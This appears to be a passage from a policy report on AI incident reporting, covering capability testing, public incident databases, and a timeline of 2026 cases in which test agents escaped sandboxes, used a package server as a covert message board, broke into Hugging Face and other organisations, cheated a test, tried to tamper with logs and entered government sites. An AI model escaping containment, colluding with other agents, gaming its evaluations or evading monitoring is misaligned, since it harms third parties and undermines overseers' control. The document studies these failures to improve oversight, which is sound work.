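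The Commerce Department's letter, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal basis novel. The department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers soon sued.

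The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the order, and a person familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

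On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

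One doubt about early warning is whether officials can act fast, and in this episode they did. The episode also shows that acting on a warning nobody has assessed can do harm. For two weeks, the order stopped defenders from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. A coordinator of the kind O'Brien and co-authors proposed could have asked testers to try Amazon's tasks on other models first. That might have taken only hours, because Anthropic had already said in its 12 June statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

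Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and asked for binding rules for every frontier developer.

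Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* argued that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. A rival developer that wanted to check its own model for the same weakness had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

### What a test can miss

Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether its models would do something similar again. It gave them very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. The 56% figure would have been very useful before the break-in, but OpenAI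 built the test only because the break-in had happened.

Astra's clean record also calls for some caution, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It might leave the surrounding systems alone in a simulation and still attack them during real work. This is less of a problem when a model passes a test of ability, such as taking over a simulated network, because it can't fake a skill it lacks. A model that fails may lack the skill, or it may be holding back, or the testers may have given it too little time or poor instructions. Officials should therefore put more trust in a test that finds a danger than in one that finds nothing.

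Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in one of the UK AI Security Institute's test sets on every attempt, so the institute could not tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before the model failed.

A high score on a capability test also does not mean that a real attack would succeed. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as attackers and got usable information from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours of testing each. They judged the resulting plans largely viable. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported their view that a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the products supplied, and the investigators acknowledged that they had run too few trials for statistical significance.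 The public learned of the results on 18 November, at least five months after the tests, a delay that would have made publication a poor warning of any urgent danger.

### Whether early access could replace incident reports

If officials could examine every powerful model before its release, they might not need incident reports, and developers would avoid the legal risk of writing them. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, because the first incident could be a catastrophe and a report would do little for its victims. A test before release might lead the developer to hold the model back.

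Capability testing is much weaker for failures that depend on how people use a model or on what the model does when a task goes wrong. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, partly with the US government's involvement, but Amazon's researchers still found a way round them within days, though perhaps a minor one. Tests of hacking or chemistry would probably not have revealed that a Claude model would submit real visa applications when a practice form failed to load, so someone had to notice after it happened.

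Incident reports and capability tests also improve each other. OpenAI now runs a test on new models that is based on the Hugging Face break-in, and other developers could run it too if they knew enough about the incident. In turn, capability tests can help officials judge how serious a near miss was. An agent's clumsy attempt to enter a company's network is more worrying if the same model has recently taken over a simulated network.

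A government with a small budget could reasonably hire testers before people to read incident reports, since testers can find a danger before anyone is hurt. But relying on testers alone would be risky while developers can choose whether to give them access to models. Developers could withdraw access just as they were training their most dangerous models, and without a duty to report incidents, officials might then hear nothing.

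## What public databases and independent reports can and cannot show

Officials who hear nothing from developers can still read news coverage of AI systems going wrong. Three searchable public databases collect this coverage.

The AI Incident Database dates from 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), writes that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of failures like the one in aviation. Members of the public send in news stories. Editors, some of them volunteers, decide which stories qualify and combine those about the same event into one entry. Dixon and Frase counted 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in the database in September 2023, about five per incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

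AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has worked in much the same way since 2019, but also accepts controversies. It had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automated. Its software scans the news, groups articles about the same event, and labels the event an incident or a "hazard", the OECD's word for something that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor held about 19,565 entries on 2 December 2026, up from the OECD's count of about 18,935 on 10 November, an increase of almost 29 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries in the three months to July, fewer than two a day.

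The OECD's total is so much larger partly because it includes warnings. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those mainly recorded somebody's opinion of what might go wrong. One recorded Elon Musk telling interviewers that AI could lead to human extinction. The other eight were incidents. They included a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, and a fake photograph of an Egyptian actress looking ill, each counted as one entry.

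A single entry can also cover a large number of harms. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the chatbot Grok was producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. A database that combines stories about the same event could record all of these images as one incident.

### Why the counts rise

The editors of the AI Incident Database added 101 entries between August and October 2025, according to the numbering in Atherton (2025), *AI Incident Roundup*. They added 148 between May and July 2026, an increase of 47%. This increase does not by itself show that AI became more dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use AI, how many of its failures journalists cover, and which stories the editors accept. For example, if people used AI 20% more and journalists covered a 22% larger share of its failures, the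 count would rise by 46% even if each use was no riskier. Those percentages are hypothetical, and the database lacks the data needed to estimate the real ones.

If AI use grew while the risk of each use stayed the same, more people would be harmed, which matters to an official who has to help the victims. But that increase would be no evidence about whether newer models were harder to control.

Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer attention from the press. The OECD tries to correct for this by measuring incidents as a share of all news about AI, and that share has fallen. But more articles about stock prices and new products would also lower the share, so the fall is poor evidence that AI is getting safer.

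Definitions can affect the counts more than any of this. If the OECD stopped counting hazards, those 17 December entries would drop to eight without any change in the world. Shaffer Shane counted over 10,000 incidents in the news, while in the same year *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of just over 750.

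The mix of incidents is probably more informative than the total, because greater press interest in AI should raise the count of every kind. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Journalists may have lost interest in discrimination, but that is unlikely to explain the eightfold rise in malicious use. These trends come from an MIT tool that uses language models to sort the database's news stories, and its accuracy is still uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

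### What the databases have been good for and what they miss

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms of harm, some intentional, such as misuse, and some unintentional, such as failures of the AI system itself. McGregor says the Guardian relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale, a warning that a bank could act on. For harms that are already common and visible, a free public record may give officials all the evidence they need to begin work.

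A public database built from news stories is much less useful for events inside AI developers, because a journalist has to hear of an event before anyone can submit a story about it. Until Anthropic disclosed that Claude had invented a murder tip, a volunteer searching the news could not have found the incident.

The AI Incident Database accepts "near harms", but near misses seldom make the news. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction.

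Some harms reach the press without anyone tracing them to a particular AI system. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the coverage names Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammers used. The developer whose safeguards failed may never learn of the failure. Other harms, such as faulty software rejecting a job application, may not look like incidents even to the person affected.

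*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) concludes that databases built from media reports probably hold a small fraction of all incidents, and that they suit public accountability better than government analysis. It also raises the concern that the databases depend on continued support from the organisations that run them. The AI Incident Database has since sought sponsors among companies that sell governance and compliance services.

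### What a fuller report would contain

Dixon and Frase wrote two papers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, on how to fill these gaps. Frase sat on the board of the organisation that runs the AI Incident Database when the 2024 paper appeared, so she had a stake in the database and knew it well.

The 2024 paper recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, because each misses things that the others catch. Its best evidence comes from hospitals in New York, where the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state. The voluntary system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a ratio of more than 60 to 1 suggests that many hospitals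 did not report events when reporting was voluntary.

Dixon and Frase also credit the mandatory system with helping reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, which fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. The drop is weak evidence, because counts this small can easily change by eight from one year to the next.

A mandatory rule covers only the events its drafters thought to include. Voluntary and citizen reports can reveal failures nobody expected, if officials can compare them with other reports. American states adopted different lists of reportable hospital events, which made national figures hard to assemble.

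The 2025 paper therefore proposes a standard form to record whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, the type of harm, its cause and its severity. The form would also cover the circumstances, who was involved, how they responded and the ethical impact, and would include technical documents about the system. Severity has seven parts, including how long the harm lasted, how many people were exposed and whether it can be remedied. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form covering little more than what happened, where and with which system. Because a first report will often lack the cause, CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate.

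Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for near misses but voluntary for hazards, which they describe as unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. That keeps the number of reports down. But a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet looks more like a hazard than a near miss, so developers could choose not to report it.

The OECD published a shorter form in March 2025, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose its 29 questions from 88 in four existing schemes. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Anyone could report, and countries could add compulsory questions.

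The names of the AI system and its developer are both optional on the form. This makes sense for a scam victim who doesn't know which tool the scammer used. But it is a serious weakness for early warning, because officials who don't know which model was involved can't warn its other users or notice that two incidents involve the same model. A government could solve this by requiring companies to name the system and leaving the name optional for everyone else. Perset and colleagues planned to test the form by opening the OECD's monitor to public submissions, but in December 2026 the OECD still described the monitor as automated and following the media.

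### What developers cannot see

Reports from developers, by contrast, can miss what happens when other people use their models. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, has no way to watch what people do with it. Other companies rent a model and build it into their own agents. If a shop's purchasing agent orders the wrong goods, the shop sees the bill and the agent's builder may have a log of the order, but the model's developer may have seen only some ordinary-looking text.

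*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, responds to a New York law that regulates frontier models and defines them by the computing power and money spent on training. Matias and Zhang consider a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto even more concerning than the break-in at Hugging Face. The Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. A rule that covered only the largest developers could miss such an attack completely.

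Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls. They would extend that duty to everyone in the chain between the developer and the user. They warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator who asks an agent why it did something should therefore check the answer against logs, which the company running the agent is likely to hold.

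Matias and Zhang are right about the gap, but their remedy could produce a great many reports. Meta's Muse agents reached over four million users within weeks of their release in September 2026. If every business that used an agent had to report each serious mistake, officials would probably receive more reports than they could handle. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which would help the businesses more than the officials. Requiring reports only from the companies that build and distribute agents, and letting everyone else report voluntarily, would be more manageable.

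### Reports from outsiders

The proposals for voluntary reporting would draw on several groups, who see different things. Users see harmful answers, but not how often other people get them. Companies that are attacked or defrauded notice stolen data or missing money. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out, and the victim of such a large loss knows about it long before any developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in in July 2026 before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Outside researchers can repeat a failure under controlled conditions and test whether it affects other models. Only employees are likely to know about a danger that a developer found during internal deployment and didn't disclose, which is why whistleblowers are important and why some laws now protect them.

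Croxton and colleagues proposed a single national hub for all of these groups, probably at NIST, which already analyses reports of software flaws and has no power to punish anyone. People who submit reports could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. To encourage reporting, the hub might give contributors earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. Croxton and colleagues estimated that it would cost $10–25 million a year. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* describes the same hub and stresses that the form should require as little information as possible, so that companies do not fear leaking secrets.

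A short form and anonymity would bring in more reports, but they would also make the reports harder to check. Someone would have to separate a real discovery from a misunderstanding, a grudge or a rival's mischief. Officials could often do this quickly if they had the developer's logs, but a purely voluntary hub gives them no right to ask for those logs.

### Whether public sources could replace reports to government

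Public sources might provide most of the information needed about deepfakes, scams and other harms that many people experience. They could not replace developers' reports of dangerous capabilities or control incidents, because outsiders usually learn of these late or not at all. McGregor hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents to a shared record, but eight years later he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, largely because doing so exposes them to legal risk.

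McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they have long collected security data and companies object to it less. This is a reasonable approach for a government that needs to start quickly, but the government would have to define "security" broadly. Otherwise, it would not receive reports of incidents such as an agent sending police a false tip without breaking into anything.

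A government that receives reports from developers could check them against the public databases. If journalists covered ten reportable incidents involving one developer's models in a year, and the developer had reported only four of them, officials could ask about the other six with little effort. They could not check for unreported events inside the company this way, and would have to rely on inspections or on an employee willing to talk.

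## Who knew what, and when, in the incidents of 2026

Several events inside AI developers became public in 2026, and the published dates show how long the people affected waited to hear about them. Each case has four important dates: when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, when the developer told a victim or a government, and when the public learned of it. A long gap between the event and its discovery suggests poor monitoring. A reporting duty mainly affects the next gap, between discovering the event and telling someone.

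### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated test environments that should have kept them off the public internet.

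The first signs appeared two months before the attack. In May, agents in training runs faced tasks they couldn't complete without outside files. One agent left a note on a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission.

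Two clearer warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. Agents in the test were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the server failed under heavy use by agents. The next day staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline.

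OpenAI rebuilt the server and removed the login details that agents had been sharing. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the company's live systems, ran commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a foothold in one process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

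Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July blaming an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin, and that it had already gone to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

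Two days later, an unrelated alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking further into OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely cause of the attack, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

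### What the investigations covered

In its report, OpenAI gives a detailed timeline and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several of them.

OpenAI also brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), summarised their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent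 days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although Redwood Research's copy of the report lists dates from 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the first signs appeared, or the days when OpenAI discovered its own role. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. That evidence is unflattering enough to be credible, but a company reviewing its own conduct may not ask who chose to let a test continue, or why.

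METR has since asked developers to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

It is also unclear when OpenAI told a government. The technical timeline at the end of its report lists no such notice, but it doesn't list the notice to Hugging Face either, so the omission proves little.

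### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

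In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials from a company with the same name as a fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

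Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review had also missed a case. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of test runs with unintended internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also reported. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, and in October the company said it had still found no others as severe.

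### Government portals, visa forms and a murder tip

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got round its access restrictions. OpenAI told the Australian authorities 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, which cites the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The company said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

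In the United States, outsiders noticed the activity first. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied public traces left by agents browsing the web and alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on government sites, according to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged some of it on 25 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that one agent had used exposed login details to get Census Bureau data, which OpenAI said was not sensitive. OpenAI was still investigating an apparent but unsuccessful attempt to get into an Education Department site. Transluce also saw suspicious activity on Navy and Justice Department sites but could not tell whose agents were responsible, which leaves an agency not knowing which developer to contact.

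Anthropic's October disclosures concerned milder behaviour. Its AI agent had submitted 20 US visa applications. According to PJ Media, a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026 and places the single application before the other 19. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published its report the next day.

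The same report covered the false murder tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable". They announced the incident before Anthropic's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

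### Where the time went

The table counts days from the start of each event. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Victim or government told | Public learned | Days from event to noticing | Days from noticing to telling | Days from event to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
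| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | January | August | Not known | September | 182–242 | Not known | Not known |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Not known | 10 September | 10–25 September | Not known | Not known | 84 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May 2026 and August (year disputed) | Not known | 8 October | 9 October | Not known | Not known | 130–160, or 403–433 if the first were in 2025 |
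| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | 72 | 9 | 81 |

In the three cases with a complete set of dates, between 89% and 100% of the wait before victims were told passed before the developer noticed the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims within nine days of learning what had happened.

The public usually learned of an incident soon after the victim did. Hugging Face knew of OpenAI's role, and the State Department knew about its visa forms, only one day before the public. Confidential reporting should give officials time to respond before an attacker or a journalist hears of the problem, but officials had very little time in these cases.

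### Failures to notice and failures to tell

A requirement to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the report forward by only six days in the Philadelphia case, and not at all in the Hugging Face case or the case involving the three organisations. Anthropic did not know in April that its models had broken into a company, so it could not have reported it then. To detect this sooner, Anthropic would have had to check which tests had internet access and read the logs as the tests ran, and it now says it should have done both. After the October disclosures, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this behaviour.

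A developer can also notice something and tell nobody who could use the information. The best example predates the attack on Hugging Face, which is where the table's dates start. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were using a server in ways nobody had intended, and on 5 July that the server had been taken over. If a law had required a report within 72 hours of either discovery, the government would have heard by 30 June or 8 July, 11 days or 3 days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is the strongest evidence in the 2026 cases for a reporting duty, and it supports one that covers loss of control inside a company. Under a rule that required reports only after harm to an outsider, the first report would have come after the attack.

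Even a broad duty to report might have failed here. The staff who saw the June activity thought it was too minor to stop a test, so they probably would not have reported it. The law would have to name the behaviour, for example by requiring a report whenever an agent takes control of a system it was only supposed to use. The developer would also need an internal rule for passing the information upwards. OpenAI is now writing one, with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and clearer authority to stop a test.

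The Medicare case may belong here too, depending on when OpenAI noticed the entry, which nobody has published. If OpenAI noticed it on the day it happened, the company waited 84 days to report it, and a 72-hour rule would have brought the report forward by 81 days. If it noticed on 9 September, it reported the next day and the rule would have made no difference. A reporting form should therefore ask for the date of discovery as well as the date of the event.

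Some developers told only some of the people who needed to know. On 6 July OpenAI gave JFrog the details it needed to fix the software flaw. But other developers' agents might also look for a way out when they met an impossible task, and those developers learned nothing from a private notice to JFrog. A duty to report to government would help them, or a victim such as the Philadelphia police, only if the government passed the warning on.

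Reporting can also help other developers notice their own incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins three days after OpenAI's public announcement, having missed the earliest for about three months. If OpenAI had reported its trouble by 30 June, officials had passed on an anonymous warning the same day, and Anthropic had again taken three days, it would have found the break-ins on 3 July, three weeks earlier than it did. This estimate is optimistic, because a note about misbehaving agents on a package server would have been less alarming than news of a successful attack. Still, the events of July are evidence that one developer's disclosure can lead another to discover its own failure. A deadline placed on Anthropic alone could not have had that effect.

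### What a government could have done with an earlier report

An official who heard from OpenAI by 30 June could have asked it to suspend the hacking tests until it understood why agents were leaving each other messages. A suspension would have delayed OpenAI's research by some days and, if it had lasted past 13 July, would probably have prevented the attack, even if nobody had found the flaw in the server. OpenAI's engineers tried to repair the server in July and agents escaped again within days, so there is no reason to think that government specialists would have found the remaining flaw.

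Officials could also have helped after the attack. By 16 July law enforcement had a complaint from Hugging Face about an unidentified AI agent. If one office had held both that complaint and a report from OpenAI about agents taking over a server, someone might have connected them before 20 July. The safety filters on leading AI models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing the attack. They turned to an open model they could run themselves, as The Record reports. A government office could have asked a developer to lift those filters for a verified victim.

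Anthropic could not have alerted the organisations that Claude broke into any earlier without finding the intrusions earlier. The most consequential miss was probably the January test, which also had internet access that it was not supposed to have. If Anthropic had discovered this at the time, it might have checked its other tests before the break-ins that began in April. After 24 July, a government could have helped Anthropic reach the organisation that had not responded, and could have warned other developers to check their test suppliers.

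Australian officials lost the most usable time. With a report in June, they could have closed the gap in the Medicare portal, examined its logs while they were fresh, and looked for similar visits to other government sites. They could also have warned the United States, where agencies were still learning in late September what AI agents had done on their sites. OpenAI found that no patient records were involved, which limits the harm, but Australian authorities could not check that for themselves for 84 days.

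Earlier reports of the visa forms and the murder tip would have achieved much less. The State Department processed none of the applications, and a spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it. If HuffPost Greece has the dates right, an early report of the visa forms might have led Anthropic to stop the test after the single application in May, before the 19 in August. If the State Department official is right, the 19 came first, and noticing them in 2025 would have prevented only one more. After an early report of the murder tip, police forces could have checked their tip lines for other made-up tips. That is a good enough reason to notify them, but it would be hard to justify an emergency reporting system on that basis.

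### How much these cases can prove

Six rows are too few for reliable averages, and four of them come from one company. Anthropic looks worst in the table partly because it searched hardest and published what it found. Google's Gemini reportedly entered three companies' systems in May, which was confirmed only around 19 September, and Meta reportedly had a case in August. Without knowing when Google and Meta noticed, one can't tell a failure to detect from a failure to report.

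Most of the known cases also come from tests, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour at Hugging Face, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the three break-ins it found in July. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies that sell the products. Even if both are true, Hugging Face still suffered a real break-in during someone else's test.

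Nobody knows how many incidents went undetected. Anthropic's first review found three of the four break-ins it now knows about, and the fourth emerged only because the company was preparing files for an outside investigator. When Anthropic discovered that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors, it wrote that this suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

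METR keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries, and 25 of them involved some deception as well as overstepping. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts. This is encouraging for developers who keep and read logs, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

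### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

A sceptic can read the same dates as a success for the existing arrangements. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and warned the public three days after it ended. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic searched its records without waiting for a complaint and published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Governments could also find incidents themselves, as when the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The known harm was mostly stolen data and clean-up work. A sceptic might add that a company would be less willing to search 481 million transcripts if it faced penalties for what it found.

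The point about penalties is a good reason for a safe harbour, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could investigate an unfamiliar attack. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and a hospital or a small business would probably be more like them than like Hugging Face. Transluce's researchers could find traces of agents on public websites but could not always tell whose agents they were.

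Voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well once a developer knew it had harmed someone. By then, an identifiable victim might well have gone public first, as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both did. In late June and early July, OpenAI's agents kept getting past its controls, but there was no such victim. In its account of those weeks, OpenAI describes only one outside notice, to a software supplier. A voluntary system gives a developer the least reason to disclose problems at that stage, when a warning could still have prevented the attack.

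## What aviation and nuclear power show about reporting near misses

Airlines and nuclear plants have shared reports of near misses for about half a century, and several proposals for AI draw on their systems. Each industry built its present system after an accident that closely resembled an earlier near miss.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 miles away. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The plane hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World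 Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traced that decision to unclear procedures, which left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what.

Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same early descent on the same approach. They landed safely and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the chart. United had just started a programme that let pilots report problems anonymously and without punishment, and the crew reported their mistake through it. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), a short history by the NASA reporting system that grew out of the crash, explains that there was no accepted way at the time to spread such a warning quickly through the whole industry.

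According to the investigators, United did contact the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, through its staff at the Dulles tower. The airline came to believe that controllers would give this clearance closer to the airport and would watch the flights on radar unless they were busy. It then asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. United concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and reminded its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

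United's reminder might have saved TWA Flight 514, but it went only to United's crews. Minutes before the crash, the TWA captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route. He discussed it with his crew and again decided that the clearance allowed him to go down to 1,800 feet, which was the mistake the reminder addressed.

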